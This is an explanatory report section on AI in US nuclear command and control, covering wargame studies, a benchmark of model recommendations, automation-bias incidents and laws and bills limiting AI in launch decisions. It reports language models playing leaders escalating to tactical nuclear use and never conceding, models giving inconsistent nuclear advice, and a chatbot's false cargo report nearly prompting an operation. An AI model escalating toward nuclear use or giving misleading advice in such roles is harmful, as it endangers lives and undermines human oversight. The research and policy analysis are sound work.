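### What language models choose in simulated crises

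AI advice could make a launch more likely only if it favored launching and people followed it. Researchers have tested the first condition with games and questionnaires.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

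The 95% figure that drew attention has been used for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, threats and demonstrations. This matches the count in Payne's paper of games in which both sides signalled. Lower on the same page, Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, and his paper also reports that result.

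Both can be true, because 95% of 21 games is about 20. But the paper counts any move that scores 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, including two threats, at 850 and 950. Some of the games counted as nuclear use may therefore have involved no nuclear explosion. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents raised a lesser attack or threat to the maximum.

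The rules explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Still, no model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or retreat, even when it was losing.

The finding most relevant to NC3 is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline could behave quite differently in a crisis with only minutes to decide, so anyone buying one for STRATCOM should test it with and without deadlines.

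The games are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, because no human took part and the models acted as leaders. In practice, models advise human strategists, as Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

In a larger test that came closer to the role of adviser, models chose nuclear use far less often than in Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses in each of 76 escalation scenarios, with no territory to win. The test varied the country and the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which suggests that much of the escalation in Payne's games came from the rules and from playing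 against an opponent.

The benchmark also found that the models' advice on escalation was inconsistent, which would matter even for a cautious adviser. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human experts to compare with, so nobody knows whether a panel of generals would answer more consistently.

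### Whether people go along with the machine

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study suggests that training can reduce the bias. That is reassuring about the officers who staff the warning centres, but less so about presidents, who make the launch decision and may have had no such training.

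The evidence from recent wars looks worse. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often rubber-stamped the choices of a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. It also describes a US strike that killed more than 150 people, mostly children, at a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

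US forces hit 1,000 targets that day. People who approve strikes at such a rate can easily slip into a routine. A president who faces one nuclear decision in his life does not run that risk, but he also has no practice at making such a decision.

The case closest to nuclear weapons is the false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The false intelligence report circulated across the military during the war with Iran, and planes were in the air before officials realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation.

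According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

Keating sees this as a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the analyst deferred to a machine or was just careless. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the source.

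The incident shows that a chatbot far outside NC3 can lead US forces to move against a nuclear-armed country, even with humans involved at every step. Humans also caught the error, but they had more time than a missile warning allows, and they could turn the planes around, which is impossible with a launched missile.

Lin considers a nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start with a surprise missile attack, so a surprise attack may be the wrong comparison. In a conventional war, leaders might have days or weeks to decide and more time to check, but they would depend heavily on intelligence reports about what the other side was moving and why. The rule about two kinds of sensor is meant to confirm missile attacks, so it would not have caught a false report about a ship's cargo.

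## What the 2023 bill, the Biden–Xi statement and the 2026 bills forbid

The attempts to keep AI out of launch decisions build on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive branch's periodic statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" makes this promise broad. Software that filters satellite data before officers brief the president helps to inform his decision, so the promise appears to cover the assessment of warnings as well as the final order. But it does not specify how much the human must do, so an officer who glances at a machine's summary and passes it on is still in the loop.

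The promise probably still stands. The Congressional Research Service quoted it in August 2025 without mentioning any withdrawal, and a senior defence official repeated the gist of it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But it is only a policy, so a president can replace it with a new review without asking Congress.

### What the defence acts for 2025 and 2026 did

Congress wrote part of the promise into Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

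That wording no longer includes "informing". The policy would allow an AI system to report to the president that an attack was under way, as long as people carried out his order. The section also contains no ban, spending limit or penalty.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. The provision can't ensure this, because it is worded as what "should" happen. The group's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, made the more modest point that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, wanted Congress to go further. Its *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* asks for the policy to cover every strategic decision about escalation, because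 AI "should never decide whether to start a war".

In Section 1638, Congress also encourages laboratory work, expressing the view that AI could improve the modelling of weapons "in support of stockpile stewardship", the official term for keeping old warheads reliable without testing them. Los Alamos announced its agreement with OpenAI the month after the act became law, and much of the work it says it does with o3 fits the definition of stockpile stewardship.

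The NDAA for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, seems to have added nothing on AI and launch decisions. It has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI lists five AI provisions as particularly important, including a steering committee on future AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none concerns nuclear launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, doesn't mention AI in launch decisions either. All three sources are selective, so the act may still contain a minor clause on the subject.

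One of the nuclear provisions makes permanent the rule that the Air Force must deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles. Lin thinks these silo-based missiles make a false warning more dangerous. Another provision creates an NNSA programme to develop new or modified nuclear weapons in five years instead of the usual 10 to 15. That deadline will presumably make the laboratories more eager to use AI.

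### The Markey–Lieu bill

Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck backed it in the House, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The bill would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, or to use such a system to select or engage targets "for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". Because the ban applied to all federal funds, it would have bound the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon.

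The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It means a weapons system that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". They defined meaningful human control as human control of two things:

- the selection and engagement of targets
- the time, location and manner of use

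These definitions are hard to reconcile, because a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets would seem, almost by definition, to lack human control of target selection. The sponsors may have been thinking of a system that could act alone but that people supervise closely.

Either way, the bill was aimed at machines that can attack. If STRATCOM bought software that ranked strike options for the president, the software would probably not count as an autonomous weapons system, because it could not engage a target. The ban would then not apply, even if presidents always chose the option it ranked first. The bill also leaves open whether someone who approves a machine's list of targets has controlled which targets are selected.

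The bill's findings quote the 2022 promise and a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" on human authorisation and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. They also cite humanitarian law and the millions of people a large nuclear war would kill. So the sponsors meant to turn existing US policy into law, and perhaps to set an example abroad.

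The 2023 bill never became law. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA lists it as defunct. Some websites wrongly say it passed, perhaps confusing it with Section 1638. Encode names Markey and Lieu among that section's champions, so they did get a provision into the NDAA, but it is much weaker than the spending ban they had proposed.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans must keep control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. The summary covers this in one sentence, followed by a vaguer one about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

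The summary does not define human control or provide for verification, which would be hard in any case. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a country could change the software in a command centre the day after they left.

The sentence is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision. Either country could use AI to assess missile warnings or rank targets without contradicting it, as long as a leader gave the order.

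That probably made it easy to accept. Neither leader seems to have given up anything he wanted, since Shanahan saw no sign that any nuclear state planned to automate the decision. The statement still has some value, because a government that fears its rival has automated its launch system may feel pressure to strike early or to automate its own, and China had joined the United States in rejecting automated launch. But it was a political statement, so it put no legal duty on Trump when he succeeded Biden two months later.

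### The 2026 bills

Several senators proposed limits on military AI in 2026. Liang attributes the proposals to growing unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy.

Elissa Slotkin introduced the first of the 2026 bills on 17 March, about three weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Her Senate bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not its nuclear ban.

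The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its draft of the NDAA for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang reports that most of the AI language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. That gives the ban better prospects than a bill with only one sponsor.

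The two bans sound alike but could have different effects. The committee's wording clearly forbids an AI system from deciding on a nuclear strike, even if human crews turn the keys. Slotkin's wording might allow this, because humans would carry out the launch and her text does not mention decisions, though she surely meant to stop a machine from making the decision. If the president decided and an AI system helped send his order to the crews, Slotkin's wording could forbid that, while the committee's would seem to allow it.

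Kirsten Gillibrand's Senate bill of 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, goes further. It would ban the Defense Department from using AI to select nuclear targets as well as to execute a launch. Liang notes that the committee left a targeting ban out of its draft.

Her bill also sets rules for AI that the Pentagon would be allowed to use. Before the military deployed AI for a use the bill treats as "high-consequence", a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented how it could fail and prepared a fallback. The Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment of each type. Someone with the power to override the system would be accountable for it and would need access to the information behind its recommendations "to the extent technically feasible", a qualification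 that could weaken the requirement considerably for today's language models.

These rules come closest to dealing with the problem of misleading advice. The bill expressly allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision support, so long as it does not replace accountable human judgement. It might therefore allow a tool that suggested nuclear targets to a planner, but would forbid one that chose them. In practice, the difference between the two would depend on how often the planner disagreed with the tool.

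The bill's drafting is inconsistent in places. It bans AI for nuclear targeting and launch outright, yet also lists those uses among the ones that need a senior official's approval. Its definition of high-consequence AI covers any use relating to NC3, but its list of uses the defence secretary must designate omits missile warning. A secretary who wanted to avoid the extra scrutiny could argue that warning software was exempt until he designated it.

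*Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), an article on the military affairs site *Small Wars Journal*, describes a tension between the bill and the speed of modern targeting. It cites an expected rise from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope". This objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, because STRATCOM plans most strikes long in advance and people have time to check the targets.

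Adam Schiff's Senate bill of 8 June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is the closest match to the 2022 promise. It would forbid using AI to remove a human from decision-making on "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", including nuclear ones. The ban would apply even if nobody intended that outcome. But an officer who always accepts the AI's output has not been removed, so automation bias could weaken human control without any violation of the law.

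None of the 2026 texts seems to be law yet. The House passed its version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). Liang describes the House committee's draft as less detailed than the Senate's. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons but let it decide more of the details.

The full Senate had not passed its version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defence spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, appears to date from mid-November and still refers to the NDAA by its Senate bill number. Congress finished the previous year's act on 17 December, so a late agreement would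 be normal. Negotiators could still drop or rewrite the nuclear ban. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress is urging Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act.

| Text | Who is bound | What it rules out | Decision support | Energy Department laboratories | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The executive branch | Having no human in the loop for actions that inform or execute the president's nuclear decisions | Covered, but allowed with a human in the loop | Only if their work informs or executes such a decision | Policy |
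| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | All federal agencies, through their funds | Launch or targeting by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control | Probably not covered | Yes, but their known AI work is not of this kind | Expired |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The US and China, politically | Giving up human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not mentioned | Political statement |
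| Section 1638, NDAA for 2025 | The US government, as a matter of policy | Nothing outright; AI "should not" compromise safeguards | Encouraged in warning and planning, with care | Yes, and it encourages AI for weapons modelling | Law, but only a policy statement |
| Slotkin's bill, 2026 | Defense Department | AI in executing a launch or detonation | Not covered | No | Proposed |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Defense Department | AI in selecting nuclear targets or executing a launch | Allowed, with approval and oversight for high-consequence uses | No | Proposed |
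| Schiff's bill, 2026 | Defense Department | Using AI to remove a human from informing or executing the president's decisions | Covered, but allowed if a human stays involved | Only for AI made for the Defense Department or shared with it | Proposed |
| Senate committee's NDAA draft, 2026 | Defense Department | AI in the decision to launch or detonate | The nuclear ban does not cover it | Apparently not | Proposed |

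### Whether any of this would affect a laboratory partnership

None of these texts would stop OpenAI from supplying Los Alamos. The 2026 proposals apply to the Pentagon, but the laboratories answer to the Energy Department. Extending the bans to the Energy Department would change little, because a scientist who asks o3 about ageing plutonium is not choosing a target or launching a weapon.

Some of these measures could affect how the laboratories' work is used later. Schiff's bill covers AI that someone else has "shared with" the Defense Department. If Los Alamos adapted a model and passed it to STRATCOM, as critics fear, the ban would apply to the model there. The ban would forbid any use that removed the human, but it would not prevent the transfer.

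Gillibrand's bill would require companies that supply advanced models to the Pentagon to report security breaches within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour, such as deception, within seven days. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos would not trigger this duty, but its Pentagon contract could. The Pentagon could then tell the laboratories about a fault in a model they also use.

Of these measures, only Section 1638 is already law and applies to the laboratories. If Sandia used AI to design the coded locks on warheads, the policy on safeguards would be relevant, though Congress provided no specific way to enforce it. The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills would not cover the Genesis challenge on detecting nuclear or radiological attacks while it remained an Energy Department project. Gillibrand's rules could apply if the Pentagon used the resulting system for missile warning.

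### Whether the bans are redundant

One could argue that these bans are pointless, because only the president can order a launch, the 2022 promise already keeps humans involved, and Lin says nobody in government is proposing to let AI decide. The Markey–Lieu bill's own findings describe human authorisation as existing policy. Slotkin's text could even do some harm if its wording made Pentagon lawyers nervous about software that helps transmit a president's order reliably.

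An administration can change policy without Congress, and the Pentagon's AI policy did change in 2026. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Liang does not say that either order affects nuclear launch, but they show how easily an administration can revise such policies.

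The contracts give Congress another reason to legislate. A company that has agreed to allow every lawful use probably cannot refuse a request just because it conflicts with a posture review, which is not a law. If Congress banned the use, both the company and an officer could refuse.

The argument that the bans are redundant is strongest for the launch order, because no official is asking to automate it, and much weaker for decision support, which STRATCOM openly wants. The 2022 promise does not require anyone to test an AI warning system realistically or to tell Congress before using it, but Gillibrand's bill could require both.
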